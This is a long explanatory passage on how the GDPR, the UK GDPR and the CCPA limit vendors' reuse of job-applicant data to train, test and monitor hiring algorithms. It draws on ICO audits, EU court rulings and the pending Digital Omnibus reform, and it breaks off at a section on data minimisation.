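# Algorithmic hiring and personal-data law: how the GDPR and the CCPA limit the use of applicant and employee data

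## How job applications become AI data, and which laws apply

Algorithmic hiring is the use of software to automate or assist decisions about recruiting and evaluating workers. Employers use it to advertise vacancies, search databases of candidates, rank CVs, score recorded interviews and predict which employees will leave. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, cites a count of more than 250 AI tools for human resources work and an average of more than 100 candidates per job posting.

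The vendors of these tools build and check them largely with records of real job applicants. They also need these records to find out whether a tool treats men and women, or different ethnic groups, alike. Data protection law limits who may collect such records, what else they may do with them and how long they may keep them. The main laws are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the UK's separate version of it (the UK GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA).

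### The life of an application record

Suppose an accountant applies for a job at an insurance company by uploading a CV and answering a few questions on its careers page. A vendor's system often runs that page, in which case the vendor holds the applicant's record from the start. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, audited such vendors between August 2023 and May 2024. According to its report, *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), a typical record held a name, contact details, career history, skills and qualifications. Many vendors processed more than that if the employer told them to.

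Next, a model scores the record. It may grade the CV, estimate how interested the candidate is, or predict whether the employer will move the candidate forward. Vendors had designed the audited tools to support human recruiters, who would make the decisions. However, the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026), which draws on conversations with over 30 employers, concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were probably letting software decide without meaningful human involvement. Those employers had volunteered to talk, so the finding is weak evidence of how common this is across the economy.

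The insurer then rejects the accountant or offers an interview, and later perhaps a job. If it hires the accountant, it will later add performance ratings, maybe a promotion, and eventually a leaving date. Any of these outcomes can serve as a label, the answer that a model learns to predict. Fabris and colleagues describe a feedback loop in this process. A dismissal, for example, shortens an employee's tenure, and the models that find and screen the next applicants try to predict tenure.

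The employer usually decides how long the vendor keeps the record, and the ICO found that this was normally one or two years after the vacancy closed. Almost all the vendors in the audits had trained and tested their tools on applications they already held for employers, usually after removing or replacing the identifying details. Most of them pooled the applications of all their customers to build one central model, so the CV that the accountant sent to one insurer now helps to train a product that other employers use.

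The training data records employers' past decisions, which are a poor guide to who could do the job. According to Fabris and colleagues, errors in hiring data differ between groups and matter most in the labels, because the labels reflect the biases of the people who did the rating. If supervisors underrate women, a model trained on their ratings will treat the low ratings as accurate. Early rejections also distort the data. An applicant whom a recruiter screens out never gets a performance rating, so a group that recruiters reject unfairly will be scarce among the examples of good employees. Deleting the gender or ethnicity field does not fix the problem, since a name or a list of spoken languages can reveal much of the same information.

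### Training, testing and monitoring

Vendors use application records for three jobs, and each needs different data.

During training, the software predicts the label for each past application, compares the prediction with the actual outcome, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. This requires many applications with known outcomes, but not names or addresses. The vendor doesn't need to know applicants' ethnicity either, unless it uses a method that corrects for bias during training.

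Testing before launch can use fewer records, but the model must not have seen them before, because it may do well on familiar examples and badly on new ones. Vendors measure accuracy with figures such as precision (the share of recommended candidates who were suitable) and recall (the share of suitable candidates the model found). The test set should also be representative, meaning that its mix of people matches that of the applicants the tool will assess. To test for bias, the vendor has to know which group each person belongs to. One vendor in the ICO audits had divided its database at random between training, testing and validation, and could not show clearly how it kept the parts separate. Dividing an unbalanced database at random also produces a test set that is unbalanced in the same way.

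Monitoring after launch uses each live applicant's score, what the recruiter did next and the applicant's group. Vendors need to monitor because they update their models and the people who apply change. A vendor can compare the groups' selection rates straight away, but it may wait months or years to learn who was good at the job. Most vendors in the audits repeated their accuracy tests from time to time, especially before an update. Monitoring can also produce new training data. At one vendor, recruiters changed grades they thought were wrong, and the model learned from the changes.

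The usual measure of bias at the testing and monitoring stages is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group with the highest rate

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the rates are 50% and 35%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.7. The four-fifths rule treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, and many of the vendors in the audits used 0.8 as their minimum. It is only a rule of thumb, because a ratio of 0.7 may have an innocent explanation and a tool with a ratio of 0.85 may still discriminate.

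### What counts as personal data, and who answers for it

Article 4 of the GDPR, reproduced in *CHAPTER I* on the website of Luxembourg's data protection regulator, the CNPD, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The accountant's CV qualifies, and so does the score the model gave it. "Processing" covers almost anything one can do with data, including storing and erasing them. Scoring an application is also "profiling", the GDPR's term for automated processing that evaluates a person, for instance by predicting performance at work.

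Article 9 of the GDPR gives stricter protection to special categories of personal data: racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Sex and age are not on the list, although bias tests routinely use both. Several vendors in the audits had predicted candidates' ethnicity from their names, and the ICO held that such predictions are special category data, just as a candidate's own answer would be.

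The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data for the controller, on its instructions. When the vendor scores the accountant's CV because the insurer told it to, the insurer is the controller and the vendor is a processor. When the vendor uses the same CV to improve a central model for all its customers, it is pursuing its own purpose, so it becomes a controller for that use, with a controller's duties. One company can therefore hold both roles over a single file. Calling a vendor a processor in a contract doesn't make it one, and the ICO found several vendors that had called themselves processors while making a controller's decisions.

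Replacing the accountant's name with a code produces pseudonymised data. Data protection law still applies, because someone who holds additional information, such as the key to the codes, can link the record to the person. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, from which nobody can identify a person by any means reasonably likely to be used. A CV without a name can still identify someone, since a particular sequence of employers and dates may fit only one person. Anonymising data is itself processing. In one case study, the ICO treated a vendor that anonymised candidates' applications for training and testing as the controller for that step, and criticised the vendor for not telling the candidates.

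### The three laws

The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) protects individuals, whatever their nationality. It binds any controller or processor that handles personal data in the context of an establishment in the EU, even if the servers are elsewhere, so it still applies to a French insurer that rents software from an American vendor. Article 3 extends the law to organisations outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Each member state has at least one independent supervisory authority to enforce the regulation. For the most serious breaches, the authority can impose a fine of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The EU AI Act, a separate law, has its own data requirements for hiring tools.

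The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU and has amended it since, so the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) differs from the EU's text, though the two still share most of their structure and article numbers. The main reforms of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Main UK Data (Use and Access) Act Provisions Enter into Force* (2026). The UK GDPR protects people whose data a UK organisation handles, and people in the UK whom a foreign organisation serves or monitors. On 30 September 2026, the Information Commission, a new body with a board, replaced the ICO as its enforcer. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) states that the regulator's role and powers stay the same.

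The CCPA protects California residents, whom it calls "consumers" even when they are applying for a job. It binds for-profit businesses that operate in the state and exceed certain thresholds for revenue or data trading, so it leaves out charities, public bodies and many small employers. Since January 2023 it has fully covered applicants and employees. The law blog Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) calls it the only comprehensive US state privacy law that does so. The California Privacy Protection Agency, now known as CalPrivacy, enforces the law alongside the state's attorney general.

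The CCPA is a consumer law, and parts of it are hard to apply to the workplace. For example, it is unclear whether the right to obtain specific pieces of one's personal data covers an employee's own work product, according to *California Privacy Agency Signals Heightened Focus on Workplace Privacy*, an article from the employment law firm Littler. Littler also observes that CalPrivacy has aimed its enforcement almost entirely at the consumer side. An exception is the agency's settlement with the retailer Tractor Supply, which the IAPP's *Don't mess up your employee privacy notice* treats as a reminder that job applicants must receive proper privacy notices. According to CalPrivacy's *Employee data*, the agency is exploring whether to change the rules for employee data, and it took a first round of comments until 20 May 2026.

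### Permission first, or limits on use

The European and Californian laws start from opposite defaults. Under the GDPR and the UK GDPR, processing personal data is unlawful unless the controller has one of the legal grounds in Article 6, which include the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation and legitimate interests. In the ICO audits, vendors acting as controllers generally relied on legitimate interests. This ground requires the controller to have a real interest, to need the processing for that interest, and to balance the interest against the person's rights. To process special category data, the controller must also meet one of the conditions in Article 9.

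The CCPA mostly allows a business to use personal data without any such ground. The business must give notice of what it collects and why, keep its use reasonably necessary and proportionate, and respect individual rights such as access, correction and deletion. For example, a business may generally sell personal data until it receives a request to stop. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), a business that sells or shares personal data must treat an automatic signal from a person's browser as a valid request to stop.

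A vendor that wants to add the accountant's CV to a European training set must be able to name its legal ground before it starts. If it has none, the use is unlawful even if the accountant never finds out or objects. In California, the argument would be about whether the notice covered this use and whether the use was proportionate. The two laws are closer than their defaults suggest, because legitimate interests is a flexible ground under the GDPR and California's proportionality requirement can rule out some reuse. California also has its own detailed rules on automated decisions.

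### Minimal data and a representative test

The GDPR and the CCPA both encourage organisations to hold less data. The GDPR does this through data minimisation, the rule that personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. Vendors in the ICO audits consistently said that this rule was in tension with statistical accuracy.

Suppose the insurer receives 400 applications, 380 from an ethnic majority and 20 from a minority. The model advances 114 of the 380, which is 30%, and 5 of the 20, which is 25%. The minority's impact ratio is 0.83, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule. If the model had advanced just one fewer minority applicant, the ratio would have been 0.67 and the tool would have failed. To get a steadier figure, the vendor needs many more applications from the minority, each with the applicant's ethnicity recorded. But the model can score a CV without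 ethnicity data, and once the vacancy is closed, the insurer has little other reason to keep rejected applicants' files.

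## When applications may be reused to train or test a model under the GDPR

The vendor wants to keep those files to improve its product. To train or test a model on them, it needs a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR. It must also respect purpose limitation, which forbids reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. The insurer collected the accountant's CV to fill a vacancy, and improving software that other employers rent is a different purpose.

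### Consent, contract and legal obligation

Consent is a doubtful basis for reusing an application because it only counts under the GDPR if the person gives it freely, and applicants are in a weak position to refuse. An applicant may suspect that leaving a box unticked will count against them, even if the recruiter never sees the answer. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, calls it problematic for employers to rely on the consent of current or future employees.

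The guidelines allow for consent when refusing it has no adverse consequences. A vendor could try to meet this condition by asking for consent after the hiring decision and hiding the answers from the employer. It would still have to let people withdraw their consent as easily as they gave it, but deleting a CV from a training set does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Most vendors in the UK audits did not rely on consent. One vendor did ask for it when using its tool for its own recruitment, but relied on legitimate interests instead whenever a candidate refused. The ICO held that this did not comply with the law.

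A contract is no better as a ground for training. Article 6 covers processing that is necessary for a contract with the person, or for steps the person requested before entering one. This arguably covers reading the accountant's CV, since the accountant asked the insurer to consider it. It does not cover training, because the insurer can assess and hire an accountant without training a model. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to the contract's purpose. The vendor's contract is also normally with the insurer, not the accountant.

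Vendors might also cite a legal obligation to justify reusing applications. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, to examine their data for possible bias. However, the EU has postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026). Until then, a vendor cannot say that the AI Act obliges it to test on real applications, and it would still have to show afterwards that the duty requires this particular use of them.

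### Legitimate interests

The remaining legal ground is legitimate interests. The EDPB explained how this ground applies to AI models in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. The opinion covers the three parts of the test in turn: interest, necessity and balance.

A legitimate interest must be lawful, precisely described and real rather than speculative. It can be commercial, as the Court of Justice accepted in a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that had passed members' data to sponsors for payment. "Making our CV-scoring model more accurate for current customers" would therefore probably qualify, but "developing future AI products" probably would not. This matters in practice because the ICO found several cases in which vendors had also used candidates' data to develop other products.

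Processing is necessary only if it actually serves the interest and there is no less intrusive way of serving it. The EDPB expects a developer to ask whether it could reach the same result with less personal data or none. Some vendors in the UK audits had built their basic tool without any personal data, then trained a separate version for each employer on data from that employer's applicants. A vendor that pools applications from all its customers has to explain why this approach would not work for its own product, and it must have worked out the answer before it starts. A good answer might be that most of its customers are too small to supply enough applications.

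The outcome of the balancing test is the hardest part to predict. It depends on how the processing affects people, what they could reasonably expect and what the company does to reduce the harm. The accountant sent a CV to an insurer to get a job there, perhaps without knowing that the vendor existed. According to the EDPB, a mention in a privacy policy is not enough to show that people expected their data to train a model. If the insurer rejected the accountant for a poor reason, the model may learn to mark down similar CVs, including the accountant's own in a later application to another employer.

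A vendor can strengthen its case for reusing applications by adding safeguards, if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. The EDPB's examples include pseudonymising the data, leaving some time between collection and training, and offering an unconditional opt-out from the start. Such an opt-out goes further than the ordinary right to object in Article 21, under which the person must give reasons relating to their own situation and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds.

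Testing should pass this balancing test more easily than training. Testing a model for discrimination protects applicants as well as the vendor, can use fewer records, and produces statistics about groups. General product improvement is a weaker interest. In the *Meta* case, the Court of Justice accepted that it might be a legitimate interest but doubted that it could outweigh the rights of Facebook's users. The Court cited the scale of Meta's processing, its effect on users, and the fact that they could not reasonably expect it. A hiring vendor holds far less data about each person than Meta does, but it uses the data for hiring, which matters more to them.

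The opinion does not give a vendor a result it can rely on. Barczentewicz, who wants a more permissive rule, complains that the EDPB left too much to the authorities' discretion. The opinion is clearer about the consequences for a vendor that gets the balance wrong. An authority can fine the company, order it to delete the training data or, where proportionate, order it to delete the model.

### Whether the new purpose is compatible

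Opinion 28/2024 deliberately leaves out the question of compatible purposes, so a vendor has to turn to the GDPR. Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging compatibility, and whether they favour reuse depends on what the vendor does with the applications.

| Factor in Article 6(4) | Training a central model for all customers | Testing the insurer's own tool for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | Weak: the insurer wanted to fill a vacancy, and the vendor wants a better product | Closer: the test checks the selection process that the applicant went through |
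| Context, especially the relationship with the person | The accountant dealt with the insurer and may never have heard of the vendor | Applicants may well expect an employer to check its own methods |
| Nature of the data | A full career history, which may hint at health or ethnicity | Often ethnicity or similar data, which weighs against reuse |
| Possible consequences | The model may score the accountant for other employers | A figure about groups, with no decision about the accountant |
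| Safeguards | Removing names, restricting access, offering an opt-out | The same, and reporting only group totals |

No single factor decides whether training is compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected. A vendor might persuade a regulator that it is compatible if the vendor removes identifying details, tells applicants early and improves only the kind of tool that assessed them. Its case weakens as it departs from these conditions, for instance by building a product that predicts resignations. If the new purpose is incompatible, the vendor needs the applicant's consent or a specific law that permits the reuse.

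The ICO was strict even about testing. Employers often ask new staff about their ethnicity for equality monitoring. The ICO accepted that these answers would measure bias more accurately than guesses based on names, but thought that reusing them to test for bias was unlikely to comply with purpose limitation.

Vendors may also be able to reuse applications for tests because the GDPR treats further use for statistics as compatible with the original purpose, provided there are suitable safeguards. The recitals add that nobody may use the results to support decisions about a particular person. Training a model that scores individuals does not fit this description, but calculating an impact ratio fits much better. A vendor would still need a legal ground, and an authority might object if the vendor then used the same records to adjust the model. In the UK, the rules on compatibility moved to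 a new Article 8A of the UK GDPR in February 2026, with much the same list of factors.

A vendor needs its own legal ground to reuse a CV, even if the new use is compatible with the original purpose. According to recital 50 of the GDPR, compatible reuse needs no separate legal ground, which helps an organisation that reuses data it collected itself. The vendor's position differs because it held the CV on the insurer's behalf and becomes a controller only when it starts using the CV for its own purposes.

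### LinkedIn's AI training

LinkedIn has relied on legitimate interests on a large scale. On 3 November 2025 it extended the training of its content-generating AI models to the data of members in the EU. This included public posts and profile details such as work history, education and skills, but not private messages. LinkedIn's description of the data also included CVs and answers to application questions. The training was on by default. Members could switch it off in their settings, which stopped future use of their data but did not undo earlier training.

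The Dutch data protection authority had urged members to object before the start date. It warned that people would lose control over their data, because information is hard to remove from a model, and that LinkedIn planned to use posts and profiles going back to 2003. Someone who described a job on LinkedIn in 2003 could hardly have expected the description to be used to train a generative model, which counts against LinkedIn in the balancing test. But LinkedIn did offer the kind of unconditional opt-out that the EDPB recommends.

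LinkedIn also has an advantage over most hiring vendors because its members have accounts, so it could notify them and give them a setting to change. The accountant has no account with the insurer's vendor. Unless the vendor or the insurer writes to rejected applicants, they will probably never learn of any reuse they could object to.

In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram, and accepted Meta's claim of legitimate interests. The ruling was preliminary and concerned posts that anyone could read. Applicants expect only a few recruiters to see their applications, so the ruling is of limited help to a hiring vendor.

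### When the vendor is responsible

Who is responsible for the training depends largely on how the vendor builds its product. A vendor that trains one central model on many employers' applicants is the controller. The ICO reasoned that the vendor's customers can't be, because an employer that buys the tool next year cannot have controlled training done last year. One vendor had trained its search tool before it had any clients but wrongly considered itself a processor, so it had never identified a legal ground for the training.

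A vendor that trains a separate model for each employer may be a processor, but only if the employer gives explicit instructions and has real control over the purpose and the data, and the vendor does not reuse the data for itself. The contracts in the audits were often too vague to show that these conditions were met. Some did not explain what would happen to information in the model if the contract ended. If the vendor kept the model and offered it to the next customer, it would be hard to argue that the vendor was still following the first customer's instructions.

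Building a separate model for each employer simplifies the legal position but leaves less data for testing each one. If the vendor may use only the records of the insurer in the earlier example, it can test the tool on only 20 applicants from the ethnic minority. Pooling records from 50 similar employers would raise that number to 1,000, but the vendor would then be the controller and would have to justify using all 50 sets of applications.

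The insurer, as the employer, also needs a legal ground to let its vendor train on applications, because it is passing personal data to another controller for a new purpose. A clause in the vendor's standard terms about "improving our services" does not provide one. The EDPB also expects an organisation that deploys someone else's model to make appropriate checks on whether the developer trained it lawfully. This matters even for an insurer that never shares its own applicants' data, because the model it rents may have been trained on data from other employers' applicants.

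### What the UK audits found

The ICO's audits show how vendors dealt with these rules. The audits covered tools for finding, screening and selecting candidates, but not generative AI or biometric tools such as emotion detection in video interviews. Auditors read each vendor's policies, interviewed its compliance and technical staff, and inspected design documents and system specifications. They looked at the same ten areas each time, including purpose limitation, training data and bias.

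The ICO issued 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. Vendors accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and the remaining 3% in part. The ICO later confirmed that vendors with serious outstanding problems had started work on them.

Most vendors had reused candidates' data for training and testing, and often could not show that this was compatible with the original purpose. Vendors that relied on legitimate interests had not always carried out the balancing assessment or told people about the processing.

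The audits also covered vendors that build databases of potential candidates from public profiles on social media and job sites. One bought profiles in bulk without checking where they came from or whether its use was compatible with the original purpose. These vendors have a weaker connection to the people concerned than the insurer's vendor does, because the people in their databases may not have applied for any job.

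These findings do not prove that most of the reuse was unlawful. The GDPR requires controllers to be able to show that they comply, so failing to demonstrate compatibility is itself a breach, but some vendors might have demonstrated it if they had done the analysis. The report also uses words such as "many" and "several" instead of exact numbers, and the audits were voluntary, so vendors that expected problems could decline. Those that agreed were probably more careful than average, yet even they had often not done the paperwork for a central part of their business.

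### Two court cases on testing with real records

The Court of Justice has considered a case about test data. Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, had a server fault in April 2018 and copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It fixed the fault but did not delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker got into the database, which held data on about 322,000 people, and told the company. The Hungarian data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints, then about €248,000.

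The EU Court of Justice ruled in October 2022 (C-77/21) that purpose limitation does not forbid a company from copying customer data into a database for testing and correcting errors, if this is compatible with the original purpose under the Article 6(4) factors. It found a specific link between the two purposes because errors could disrupt the service customers had paid for, and customers could expect the company to fix them. However, the company could not keep the data once it had finished the tests.

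The *Digi* judgment supports an insurer that copies some recent applications to find out why its careers page keeps losing attachments. It gives less support to a vendor that trains a central model. The company in *Digi* used its own customers' data to repair the service it owed them, whereas a rejected applicant gets nothing from a better ranking tool. A bias test falls between the two because it checks the process that the applicant went through, but usually too late to help that applicant.

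Article 88 of the GDPR allows member states to adopt more specific rules on data in the employment context, including recruitment, by law or through collective agreements. These rules must include suitable measures to protect workers' dignity and fundamental rights. In a 2023 case about teachers in the German state of Hesse, the Court of Justice held that a national rule that merely repeats the GDPR doesn't qualify. The ruling cast doubt on the main German provision on employee data, which has nearly the same wording as the Hesse rule and also covers job applicants. A vendor that operates across the EU therefore has to check national employment law as well as the GDPR.

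In *MK v K GmbH* (C-65/23), a German company transferred employees' records to its parent company in 2017 to fill Workday with data for testing. Workday is a cloud-based system for managing personnel, which the corporate group planned to introduce throughout the group. An agreement with its works council allowed the company to transfer certain details, such as names, start dates, places of work and business contact details, but it also sent others, including salaries, home addresses, marital status, social security numbers and tax numbers. MK, an employee who chaired the works council, sued for €3,000 in damages.

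The Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment matters, asked the Court of Justice how far such an agreement can authorise data processing. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that a collective agreement under Article 88 must comply with the GDPR's general rules, including the requirement that processing be necessary, and that national courts must be able to review this fully. An employer and a works council therefore cannot simply agree that a test needs real data.

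In May 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded MK €200 (8 AZR 209/21). It found that transferring the extra details had not been necessary for any legitimate interest, and that losing control over them was itself damage. It did not decide whether the company could lawfully test with the details that the agreement did cover, because MK had dropped that argument. The ruling therefore does not forbid testing with real records, but it shows that a court will examine each data field separately, and few tests of a personnel system need an employee's real tax number.

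€200 is a small sum for one employee, but a hiring vendor may hold the records of many people. If 100,000 applicants each won that amount, the vendor would owe €20 million. In practice, few would sue over €200, and most would never learn they had a claim.

### The pending reform

The European Commission wants to settle part of this argument by amending the GDPR. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. A new Article 88c would have stated that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. Barczentewicz describes this as a bargain in which developers would get a clearer legal ground and people would get more information and an unconditional right to object.

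Many governments disliked the idea. In March 2026, Latvia raised concerns that Article 88c would affect the GDPR's technological neutrality, the principle that the same rules apply whatever technology a company uses (Council of the EU, 2026). In April, the member states explicitly opposed the clause in their compromise text, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Their position was stricter than that of the EU's data protection authorities, which Agence Europe reported had supported the clause in February on condition that it came with safeguards. By May, the unconditional right to object had been removed, and much of the clause's content had moved into a recital, an explanatory passage that is not binding in the way an article is.

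In June the Cypriot presidency asked the member states' ambassadors to approve a negotiating position, after seven meetings and five compromise texts, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). The member states agreed only in the autumn, after Ireland had taken over the presidency. A draft leaked in September put the AI clause back into the articles as Article 88bis, and ETUCE, the European federation of education unions, urged governments to reject it in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026). The governments approved their position on 21 October, as the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) confirms, and published it as document ST 14756/2026.

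Article 88bis would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, the balancing test would still apply because it is part of Article 6(1)(f), and the ordinary right to object would also remain. Many AI developers already rely on legitimate interest, so the article would mainly confirm a disputed practice. A separate, narrow exception for sensitive data would cover only data that end up in a training set incidentally.

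If this reading is right, the insurer's vendor would gain less than the headlines suggest. It would no longer have to argue that training AI can be a legitimate interest, but it would still have to show that it needs the applications and that its interest outweighs the applicants' rights. The clause deals with the legal ground, and nothing in Cornelißen's account suggests that it would make every reuse compatible with the original purpose. Many vendors in the UK audits failed to meet that compatibility requirement.

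noyb, the privacy group led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, reads the same text very differently. Its *AI* (2026) argues that the clause would automatically make processing personal data "in the context of AI" lawful and that companies' commercial interests would generally prevail. It adds that the clause's safeguards are empty because they refer to duties that apply anyway. The point about safeguards is convincing, but "automatically" seems to go too far, since the clause refers to a provision that contains a balancing test. *The Digital Omnibus*, from the digital rights network EDRi, objects more carefully that a special rule for AI could create a presumption that large-scale reuse is acceptable. Even with the balancing test unchanged, this could happen if authorities and courts took the clause as a sign of how lawmakers wanted them to apply the test.

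Supporters of the reform mostly argue from cost and legal certainty. Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister, said the Council's measures would reduce compliance costs and boost innovation, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Barczentewicz argues more specifically that the EDPB left the main questions about AI training open, so the legislature, not the regulators, should answer them. This is a fair criticism of the current law for a vendor that has to decide today whether it may use last year's applications.

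Half of German companies say that data protection hinders their use of AI, according to *Wirtschaft will Entlastung beim Datenschutz* (2026) by Bitkom, an association of digital businesses. A later Bitkom release, *Datenschutz stoppt Innovationen in 6 von 10 Unternehmen* (2026), reports that data protection has stopped innovations in six out of ten. These are companies' own assessments, and Bitkom campaigns for the reform. The figures also concern data protection in general, so they cannot show how much the legitimate-interests clause would help.

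Trade unions are worried about a different part of the package, which affects workers' requests for their personal data. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the Commission's proposals to four past workplace cases. The researchers concluded that employers could more easily refuse these requests if they believed a worker was collecting evidence for an employment dispute. For rejected applicants, such a request is one of the few ways to find out what a vendor has done with their CV. If the right of access became narrower while the right to train on applications became wider, applicants would find it harder to check how vendors used their data.

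Accounts of Germany's position in the Council differ. noyb writes that Germany supported the AI clause, while Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Both could be true, because the German objections that Rudl and Cornelißen describe concern trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment. Germany may therefore have accepted the AI clause but rejected the package.

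None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must agree on its position before negotiations with the Council can begin, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Two committees share the work, and one of their lead negotiators, the Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand, has been openly sceptical. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members had proposed to the privacy parts of the package. In early October the political camps were still far apart, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). On 2 December, Euronews' *Umfrage* (2026) reported a survey in which most Europeans did not trust big technology companies with their data for AI, and said the EU still intended to write the legitimate-interests rule into law. EU leaders had wanted agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026, but the Parliament's timetable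 already rules that out.

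## Data minimisation and deletion

Even with a legal ground and a compatible purpose, the vendor may use only data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for that purpose (data minimisation, Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR). It must not keep data in a form that identifies people for longer than the purpose requires (storage limitation, Article 5(1)(e)). The UK GDPR contains the same two rules.

### The necessity test, field by field

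In practice, the controller first names the purpose precisely enough to tell whether a given data field serves it. "Improving recruitment" is too vague, but "ranking applicants for an accounting job by relevant experience" is precise enough. The controller then asks what would go wrong without each field and drops any it doesn't need. For each field it keeps, it looks for a less intrusive version, such as an age band instead of a date of birth. Finally, it sets a deletion date.

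Under the EDPB guidance quoted in *Configurable Per-Query Data Minimization for Privacy-Compliant Web APIs* (2022), minimisation applies to the type, volume and level of detail of data. A vendor therefore has to justify how many applicants it includes and how precisely it describes them, as well as which fields it collects.

The Court of Justice took a strict view of necessity in *Mousse* (C-394/23, 2025). SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets, required customers to choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" so that it could address them properly. The Court held that this was not indispensable to selling a ticket, since the company could use a neutral greeting. An employer whose application form makes a title compulsory would also struggle to defend that requirement.

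For a tool that scores CVs, the procedure might produce these answers:

| Field | Scoring the accountant | Testing the scorer for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Not needed by the model; the recruiter needs it to reply | A code is enough to link the score to the applicant's group |
| Photo | Not needed | Not needed, unless the tool analyses images |
| Address | Usually not needed; the form can ask whether the applicant can get to the office | Perhaps a broad area, to check whether the tool marks down certain districts |
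| Date of birth | Not needed; a yes or no covers any minimum age | An age band, to compare age groups |
| Full job history | The relevant part, perhaps with a cut-off | The same part that the scorer saw |
| Sex and ethnicity | Not needed | Needed, to compare the groups |

The last row shows most clearly why one assessment can't cover both purposes. A vendor that collects ethnicity data for testing should store it where the scoring model cannot access it. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes such an arrangement in a study of roughly 10,000 real candidate-job pairs. Software removed names, locations and phone numbers from the CVs before any model scored them. The researchers used the candidates' self-reported gender and ethnicity only to evaluate the scores.

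Most vendors in the UK audits had worked out the minimum data their tools needed, and some had written down a justification for each field. A few of the vendors that built databases from public profiles also stored photos, which the ICO thought less essential. The ICO warned employers in a shorter notice, *Thinking of using AI to assist recruitment?* (2024), that some tools had collected far more data than they needed.

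The ICO praised one vendor for collecting no more than ten years of job history. The cut-off is easy to apply, but it could hurt an accountant who worked for fifteen years and then spent eleven at home with children, because the scorer would receive none of that job history. The vendor would need to check for such cases before deciding that older jobs are unnecessary.

Deleting the name and gender fields leaves other demographic clues, including grammar in some languages. A German CV, for example, may call a male accountant a *Buchhalter* and a female one a *Buchhalterin*. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), a study of German CVs written by language models, found that grammatical gender and word choice can still carry demographic information after anonymisation. A vendor therefore can't skip the bias test just because its model did not receive a name or gender field.

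### When too little data breaks the rule

Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate", so data that are insufficient or too inaccurate for their purpose breach the rule, as surplus data do. Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, argue that adequacy may require a controller to process more data, often where a group is underrepresented. They read the principle together with the GDPR's requirements of fairness and accuracy.

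The ICO applied this reasoning to bias tests. It told vendors that the sensitive data they used for monitoring had to be adequate and accurate enough to detect discrimination, and that guessed characteristics did not meet this standard. By the same logic, the insurer's 20 minority applicants are probably too few if the vendor's stated purpose is to test whether the tool treats minorities fairly.

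Vendors could abuse this argument, because almost any dataset could be larger and a company that wants to keep everything can always call its data inadequate. The vendor should have to show what the extra records would change, for example that they would narrow the uncertainty around the impact ratio enough to affect a decision. Adequacy may also explain why a test needs ethnicity data, but it is not a legal ground for collecting them, and the vendor must still satisfy Articles 6 and 9 of the GDPR first.

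A vendor can make better use of the records it has before asking for more. The ICO recommends k-fold cross-validation, in which the vendor divides the data into, for example, five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth and repeats until each part has served as the test. Every record is used for both training and testing, but no model is tested on records it was trained on. The method does not add data, so if the dataset includes only 20 minority applicants, the results for that group still depend on those 20 people.

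### Minimisation as an algorithm

Computer scientists have tried to replace some of the judgement in the necessity test with measurement. Biega and colleagues started this line of work by treating data as unnecessary if the system performs about as well without them.

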